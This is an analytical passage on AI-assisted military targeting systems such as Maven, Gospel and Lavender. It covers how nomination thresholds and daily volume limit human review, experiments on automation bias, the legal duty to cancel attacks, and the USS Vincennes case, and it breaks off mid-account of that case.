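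A general from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's findings in April. Central Command then held on to them, and the official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The 25 senators asked for the full report and a version for public release by 20 July. Four days after that deadline, Kaine asked who else had to sign it off. Truthdig reports that a bipartisan group of senators also tried to use the annual defence bill to freeze 75 per cent of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the investigations. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

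The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. A prosecutor considering Article 92 would need to know who received the alerts, who dismissed them, and whether that person had the authority to do so and gave a reason. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether the targeting platform recorded any of this.

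## Approving targets that software nominates

The Minab school was mislabeled in a database that people largely maintained by hand. Software can also propose new targets, in which case the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether the target is military at all. The major who accepted the phone repairers' house was in this position.

How much such a review can achieve depends heavily on the score at which the software nominates someone and on how many nominations each reviewer must handle in a day. The reviewer usually does not choose either number.

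### What Maven shows its users

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program.

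Language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Arms Control Association reports that commanders can also ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

People still confirm the software's labels, choose the weapon and order the strike. CSIS writes that Maven makes checking a label "quick and straightforward". This clearly helps when the label marks a tank in open desert, but much less when it marks a house, because a picture can confirm that the building is a house but not who uses it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm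 in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, although one algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In other tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. It was less accurate outside the deserts that dominated its training data. These figures are old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a current error rate.

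### Commanders' assurances in the Iran campaign

According to CSIS, American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times the pace they could manage before Maven existed. The White House's count for the first 38 days averages about 340 targets a day. Hudson (2026) writes in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

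On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI could turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

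Cooper did not specify who made the decisions, what evidence they saw or how long they had. Reviewers may have gained time if the seconds refer only to gathering data, but they had almost none if the seconds cover everything between detection and approval. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

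General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system and predicted that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". His view is hard to reconcile with treating Maven as ordinary office software that needs no weapons testing.

### How Gospel finds buildings

Israel's Gospel software, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. A Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished says it uses hundreds of algorithms to process intercepted communications, satellite images and social media, and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

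Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

People also decide which kinds of building the software should look for. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites press reports that Gospel's categories include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that forces attack to pressure the population. An attack on such a building could be unlawful even if the software identified it correctly, because the fault would lie in the choice of category.

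Before Gospel, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Under the newer process, an analyst vets the software's recommendation and a senior officer adds it to the target bank. The analyst can view the information behind a prediction. But senior commanders did not learn whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not have singled out the software's findings for closer questioning. One former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the source.

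### How Lavender scored people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes software called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Human Rights Watch believes that the software uses positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give it a list of known militants and data on a much larger population whose status nobody has confirmed. The software finds features that the known militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant can raise a score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, which war forces many civilians to do. Since the software has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from, staff can measure its false alarms only by checking people individually.

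Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. The sources said Lavender listed 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved its widespread use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence.

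One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added value as a human". The only identity check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not reveal that the software had flagged a man because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. Permission to bomb still depended on a separate check of expected civilian deaths.

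If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number may have been higher. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, so "affiliated with Hamas" did not necessarily mean a fighter. Officers also moved the threshold, and a sample taken at one threshold does not give the error rate at a lower one.

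The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. If Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the 37,000 people it marked, it correctly identified 33,300 militants, which is more than the highest estimate for the whole wing. The error rate could still have been 10 per cent or lower, because Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the estimates may have been low.

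It is also unclear how many of the listed people Israeli forces attacked. One source said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved automatic use of the list only after two weeks.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and deny using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. According to a longer IDF statement (2024, updated October 2026), a trained analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of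 the expected civilian harm. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target.

The Israeli military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to believe. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology.

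The two sides contradict each other less directly about the human checks, because the IDF describes what its orders require, while the officers describe what they did. The Washington Post's sources support much of the officers' account. Two of them said that when the war began, the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions. But the Post also reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal.

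*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully test these claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. A log of how long each reviewer spent on each name and which sources they opened would settle much of the dispute.

### What a threshold does to a list

An invented example shows how much the threshold affects the results. Suppose software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 98,000 people. The second column of figures shows the result if it wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent.

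| | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Other people on the list | 1,960 | 490 |
| Total | 3,760 | 2,290 |
| Share who are fighters | 48% | 79% |
| Work at 20 seconds per name | 21 hours | 13 hours |
| Work at 30 minutes per name | 1,880 hours | 1,145 hours |

A low error rate can still produce a bad list, as with the software that flagged ordinary houses in a large city. Other people outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so more than half the people on the first list are not fighters. An officer told only that the software "finds 90 per cent of fighters" could easily assume that 90 per cent of the people on it are fighters.

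For simplicity, the table keeps the share of fighters found at 90 per cent. In practice, a stricter threshold on the same software also misses more fighters. If it finds 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else, the list contains 1,400 fighters and 490 other people. A commander who runs short of targets and returns to the looser threshold adds 400 fighters and 1,470 other people to the list. Only about one in five of the new names is a fighter, compared with almost half of the full list.

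A 20-second check does little to improve the looser list. Suppose 100 of the 1,960 people wrongly flagged are women, and reviewers remove them after checking only each person's sex. The share of fighters on the list rises from 48 to 49 per cent. A 30-minute check could do far more if reviewers used the time to consult a separate source, but ten reviewers working ten hours a day would need about 19 days to finish the list, compared with a little over two hours for the 20-second checks.

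### Who sets the threshold and the volume

If those ten reviewers share the list equally, each receives about 196 wrongly flagged people and can remove at most that many. Changing the threshold to reduce the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent removes 1,470 before anyone opens a file. The person who sets the threshold therefore has more influence over who is on the list than any single reviewer.

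The daily volume matters in a similar way, because it fixes the time available:

Minutes per nomination = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ nominations

Ten reviewers who each work 600 minutes a day have 30 minutes per nomination if the commander wants 200 reviewed daily, and three minutes if the commander wants 2,000. A conscientious reviewer can spend longer on one nomination only by rushing others or missing the quota.

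In Gaza, officers reportedly changed both numbers under pressure. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at staff to bring more. Another source told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

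A longer check seems to have been possible. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 of those soldiers could have completed in about 15 days by working 12 hours a day. Some targets would have moved by then, but people rarely join or leave an armed group within a fortnight, so much of the review would still have been useful.

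David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's systems. In *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (The National, 2024), he said that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. His argument is persuasive about the threshold for flagging someone, since software that flags civil defence workers at a low score may be working as its designers intended. But it understates the software's faults if the training data was poor, although people chose that data too.

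The American military's ultimate aim is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a 2024 report cited in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If a 20-person targeting cell divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Not all of the decisions would be nominations, but if many were, the cell would have little time to review each one. CSIS does not explain who sets the confidence threshold above which Maven draws a yellow box.

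An armed force should set the threshold and the daily volume by an order that a named commander signs. The order should state the share of wrong nominations that staff found in a recent sample at that threshold, and the minimum time a reviewer must spend on each nomination. Lowering the threshold would require a new sample and a new signature. Each nomination should record the threshold in force when the software made it, so that an investigator can tell whether the phone repairers' house would have been on the list a day earlier.

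The commander who signs is answerable for thousands of names, even though nobody could check them all personally. In the example, a commander who has read the test results knows that about 1,960 people on the list are not fighters. By accepting that number and allowing 20 seconds for each name, the commander has made a decision about those people without knowing who they are. The reviewer remains responsible for what the file shows, so an officer who notices that the man on the screen is a paramedic and accepts the nomination anyway cannot blame the quota.

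According to Hudson, the House defence bill would make the Pentagon's AI policy cover software that helps to develop targets or recommend attacks. Hudson also wants a "civilian stop rule" that would suspend a system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review had finished. This would usefully limit volume after a disaster, but checking a sample of nominated targets at each new threshold could reveal a bad list before anyone attacked the people on it.

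### Could faster software leave more time for checking?

Supporters of these systems argue that speed can improve review, because software that collects data quickly leaves people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Suppose an analyst used to spend a ten-hour day on each target, with 18 minutes going to analysis and the rest to collecting data. New software cuts the collection to 12 minutes per target. If the commander still wants one target a day, the analyst can study it for more than nine hours. If the commander wants 20, each gets the same 18 minutes of analysis as before. At 40 a day, each gets 3 minutes, and the review is worse than it was without the software.

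Maven's capacity has grown enough to make this choice important. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The same fiftyfold increase appears in the title of *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary of Manson's work by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Unless the number of reviewers or their working speed has also grown fiftyfold, using all of that capacity would leave less time to review each target.

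The best-known evidence of Maven's value comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could assign some of the staff this frees up to check targets. But the comparison covers output and staffing, not how many wrong targets each cell accepted.

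CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in July 2026 that similar software could speed up ammunition resupply and air mission planning "while maintaining quality and human judgement". That is plausible for those tasks because a unit soon notices if the wrong shells arrive, whereas an error in nominating a target may go unnoticed even after the strike.

The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. RUSI's commentary accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but, in his view, not its quality.

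Armed forces could test the argument that software frees time for review, using records they already hold or could easily keep. If it is right, the logs should show reviewers spending more minutes on each nomination and opening more independent sources than before. Reviewers should also reject roughly the share of nominations that an independent sample finds to be wrong. If that share is 10 per cent but reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they are missing at least nine in ten errors.

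The most important evidence would come from checking whom the strikes hit. IEMed's *Mediterranean Yearbook 2025* (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's use of AI. Such assessments would need to report the number of mistaken strikes as well as the error rate. If better software cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent while the number of strikes grows from 100 to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from 5 to 20.

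## How well people catch a machine's errors

The major's approval protects the family in the phone repairers' house only if the major is more likely to reject a wrong nomination than a correct one. Psychologists have long studied how people treat a machine's advice, and several recent experiments have tested cadets and soldiers.

Reviewers can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

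### Early experiments with civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

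Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But much of the advice was right, and respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so changing an answer was often sensible.

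In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how a robot's random advice affected people's decisions, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

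When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they could not check its answer because the image no longer showed the correct one. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to reproduce military procedures. The participants' position most resembled that of a major who has a confidence score but no footage.

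### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, civilians switched to its answer in an estimated 18.2 per cent of rounds, and cadets in an estimated 8.3 per cent.

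This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the differences in knowledge and skill, but could not rule out other differences between the groups.

The study warns that rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 that the ship's system had correctly identified. It reports that both groups of participants rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians had five easy rounds each and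 received AI advice in about four out of nine, which makes roughly 1,560 easy rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

A much larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), but calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

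The result is a good reason not to assume that soldiers defer to machines. But it concerns how willing people are to approve recommendations, not whether they can tell wrong ones from right ones. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its output within the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers described, if superiors demand that pace.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian test of software that labels objects on a screen. The participants were 81 trainee officers (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 short clips of someone approaching friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. The labels were correct, incorrect or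 absent.

The labels made no significant difference, even when the researchers blurred the video. The trainees therefore avoided the software's errors but also missed its benefits. In one set of clips, many of them misjudged an unusually shaped camera, and correct labels did not measurably help. The researchers' model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but a 32 per cent chance when that person held the camera.

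Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees ignored the labels partly because the briefing said they could be wrong. The blurred round also had only 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Radiologists and language-model advice

Radiologists resemble image analysts more than cadets do, because they interpret difficult pictures for a living. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

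Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, reports smaller losses in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students had a similar gain but a loss of 9.6 points.

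Language models add another difficulty because they give reasons as well as an answer. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), 162 people answered questions before and after reading an AI-written analysis. Their answers improved overall, but every model except one also did non-trivial harm by leading people to abandon correct answers. Some participants had fixated on a detail the analysis emphasised or a bad outcome it described vividly. A summary of a target file could have the same effect if it dwelt on the danger of letting an enemy commander escape.

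### Why people miss errors

Trust is part of the explanation. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, participants rated the machine's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People who saw a larger gap in the machine's favour reversed their answers more often. But a machine adviser does not always have more influence than a human one. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 48 per cent changed their choice after hearing the adviser's recommendation, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study shows that advisers influenced the cadets but not whether the cadets would catch an adviser's error.

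People probably defer to machines more under pressure. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites earlier research that found this effect under stress. In the harder rounds of the 2023 aircraft experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so it is unclear which one mattered.

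In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. That is a problem for any procedure that asks only unsure reviewers to seek a second opinion. The effect of a heavy workload is harder to judge from these military experiments, because reviewing ten aircraft or twelve video clips is much less work than reviewing thirty nominations an hour.

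Reviewers may also relax when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts the wrong nominations in a batch of 1,000 from 100 to 20, but reviewers grow complacent and catch 20 per cent of them instead of 60 per cent. The number that get through falls from 40 to 16, a drop of 60 per cent, while the software's own errors fall by 80 per cent.

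Whether participants had independent evidence probably explains more of the difference between the experiments than any of these factors. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the machine's answer against and usually deferred to it. West Point cadets, who could compare the wings and tail with a guide, seldom did. The Australian trainees could see the person for themselves and disregarded the labels. The comparison is rough because the participants and counting methods also differed. The radiologists are a partial exception, since they had the mammogram in front of them and still followed bad suggestions, so evidence helps only if the reviewer can interpret it with confidence.

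### What changes in a real targeting cell

Most participants in these studies were not working officers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, notes that low stakes may make people too willing to agree with a machine. Real stakes could make officers more careful, but could also encourage what Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it lets them share the blame.

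The images were also simpler than most target files. Each showed an aircraft that was either friendly or hostile, and the experimenters knew which. Someone reviewing a house as a possible target may have to combine footage, intercepted calls and an informant's report, and may never learn whether the decision was right.

The aircraft and missile tasks test only how people respond to a machine's bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system has not prompted them. In targeting, an officer who expects the software to flag schools might stop looking for them.

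### Tests of remedies

One common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. The face-matching study found a steep drop in performance when the AI was wrong, and recommends further research on this remedy because the evidence for it is preliminary. Deciding first is not enough by itself, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants did so and then reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. It would still help an investigator see what the software contributed, for example if the log records that the major first judged a building to be a home and changed that to "command post" after seeing a high score.

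This is harder to arrange for nominations. If officers see only the buildings that the software nominated, they know what it concluded as soon as they receive a file. To prevent this, a commander would have to mix in files on buildings that the software did not nominate.

It can help to tell people how reliable a source is. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. Comparable civilians barely responded to the difference.

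A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 60 per cent dark. People without AI misclassified 4 per cent of those samples, compared with 35 per cent for people who used AI without a warning and 32 per cent for those who used it after a warning.

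The warning may have helped more once participants stopped using the AI. Working without it, those who had received no warning got 24 per cent of these samples wrong, compared with 15 per cent for those who had been warned and 6 per cent for people who had never used the AI. The AI's users had apparently learned some of its mistakes. An officer who has used the same targeting software for months may therefore be a poor choice as an independent second reader, even when working without it.

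Explanations of a machine's output can help people catch its errors or lead them to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs prompt users to verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people more willing to approve the software's recommendations, which is an improvement only if those recommendations are right.

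A more promising approach is to also show evidence against the recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which language-model analyses to show people as they predicted incomes and reoffending, including some that contradicted the AI's prediction. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. Targeting software could put the strongest evidence that a house is a family home next to the house's score, though an officer with 20 seconds to decide might not read it.

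The cadets' good results favor training, but the aircraft survey suggests that a short course could make people worse at catching errors. In that survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers. Practice on the software's known mistakes, with feedback, would probably be more useful than a general introduction to AI.

The argument for using planted errors and second readers is based more on reasoning than on these experiments. A planted error is a file with a known wrong answer, such as an ordinary home labelled as a command post. Staff remove it before it can lead to a strike. Planting these files means reviewers see errors more often, and it shows how many they catch. A second reader needs a separate source, as the Minab file showed, and should not know the first reader's decision.

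### When people and machines do better together

A person and a machine working together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes. Maven, for example, detected a person in the bushes whom human screeners had missed.

The cell experiment shows that the useful range can be narrow. On samples that were 60 per cent light, the AI was right and cut errors from 13 to 5 per cent among people who had received the warning. The table applies that group's error rates to different mixes of the two hard kinds of sample, assuming the rates stay the same.

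| Share of samples on which the machine is wrong | Machine alone: errors | Person alone: errors | Both together: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| 15% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 13% |

The person and the machine together do better than either alone only in the middle row. When the machine is very accurate, the person sometimes overrules it wrongly. When it is often wrong, the person accepts some of its errors and does worse than they would alone. Real reviewers would not have constant error rates, but an armed force could run the same comparison on its own software. It would need to test the officers alone, the software alone, and the two together.

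A good reviewer may be worth keeping even when the software is more accurate on average. The reviewer's contribution is also worth measuring, because adding a person can make the result worse.

### When a review changes the outcome

A high rejection rate does not show that a review works. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved | Right nominations approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
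|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Distrusts the software and rejects half of everything | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Uses a separate source and rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

A reviewer who distrusts the machine and rejects half its targets, without knowing which are wrong, halves the number of mistaken strikes, but the commander could do the same by attacking half as many targets. Only a reviewer with a separate source of information makes each remaining strike less likely to be a mistake.

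The experiments suggest that reviewers are most likely to catch the software's errors when they have evidence from another source, know how to interpret it and have time to use it. They also need to know how often the software fails on that kind of target, and to encounter errors often enough to keep looking for them. Catching an error makes a difference only if the reviewer's rejection stops the nomination.

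An armed force can demonstrate the effect by planting both wrong and right files and comparing how often reviewers reject each. The test has to be fairly large, because a cell that catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing almost 10 per cent of such errors, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Catching all of 300 would lower that figure to about 1 per cent. Staff should run the test at the normal working pace, including at the end of a night shift. If reviewers reject wrong files no more often than right ones, a commander who has seen the results and keeps the same procedure cannot credibly blame the major for missing the repair shop.

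## Approving the release of the weapon, and the power to stop it

If the major wrongly approves an attack on the phone repairers' house, only the person who releases the weapon, or someone who can still stop it, can protect the family. They may see something the major never saw, such as children in the yard. But they usually have the least time, and often rely on the same description of the target as everyone before them.

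### The last minutes of a strike

Before the weapon's release, someone must make a positive identification. In American practice, this means reasonable certainty that the object in view is a legitimate military target. But a pilot can match a house to the coordinates and photographs in an order without learning anything about who lives there.

The next step is clearance, the permission to attack. When aircraft support ground troops, a trained controller usually gives it by radio. Under American procedures, "cleared hot" permits one attack, while "cleared to engage" permits several within stated limits.

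After release, a shell may fly for seconds and a cruise missile for more than an hour. Whether anyone can abort the strike in that time depends on how the weapon steers. A laser-guided bomb flies towards a spot of laser light, so the crew can divert the bomb by moving the spot to open ground. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation to stored coordinates can't be diverted unless it has a data link. Quéguiner describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who had already fired at a radar when he noticed a church beside it. He steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

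### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I states that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend one. Quéguiner reads this duty as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces, including those who only carry out the attack.

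Suppose an aircrew has orders to bomb a command centre and sees a red cross on the roof. According to Quéguiner, the crew must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. If nobody can supply further information showing that the building is military, the crew may not bomb it. They cannot avoid responsibility by saying they followed orders.

Planners have the same duty. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They paused the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its pilot reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and the planners called off the attack. Quéguiner approves of the pause but says the planners could still be liable, because they should have had those doubts before the first attack.

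Proportionality is harder to judge from a cockpit. A pilot sent to destroy one of several bridges may not know the military value of destroying them all, so some lawyers would hold only the people who gave the orders criminally responsible. Quéguiner replies that a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a bridge must at least pause and ask. His answer is persuasive because the driver only has to report a fact the planners may not have known, without reassessing the whole operation.

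The duty depends on the words "becomes apparent". To fulfil it, a person needs a current view of the target, a way to reach the weapon or its crew, the authority to stop the attack and enough time to do so.

Under Article 57(1), an armed force would have a weak defence if it tried to avoid the duty by not watching the target after release, so that nothing became apparent. That provision requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and Quéguiner argues that it creates obligations of its own. If a drone is already overhead, turning its camera away is hard to reconcile with constant care.

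### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

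| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to almost 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only a code of the type airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centre | Off the usual airline path and moving to attack |

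The mistaken identification began with a manual setting. An operator selected the airliner on a console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the range of the device that read transponder codes had to be adjusted by hand, and nobody did this for almost 90 seconds. The device kept picking up signals from the airfield, and Fogarty concluded that the military code it read could have come from an aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large shared screen.

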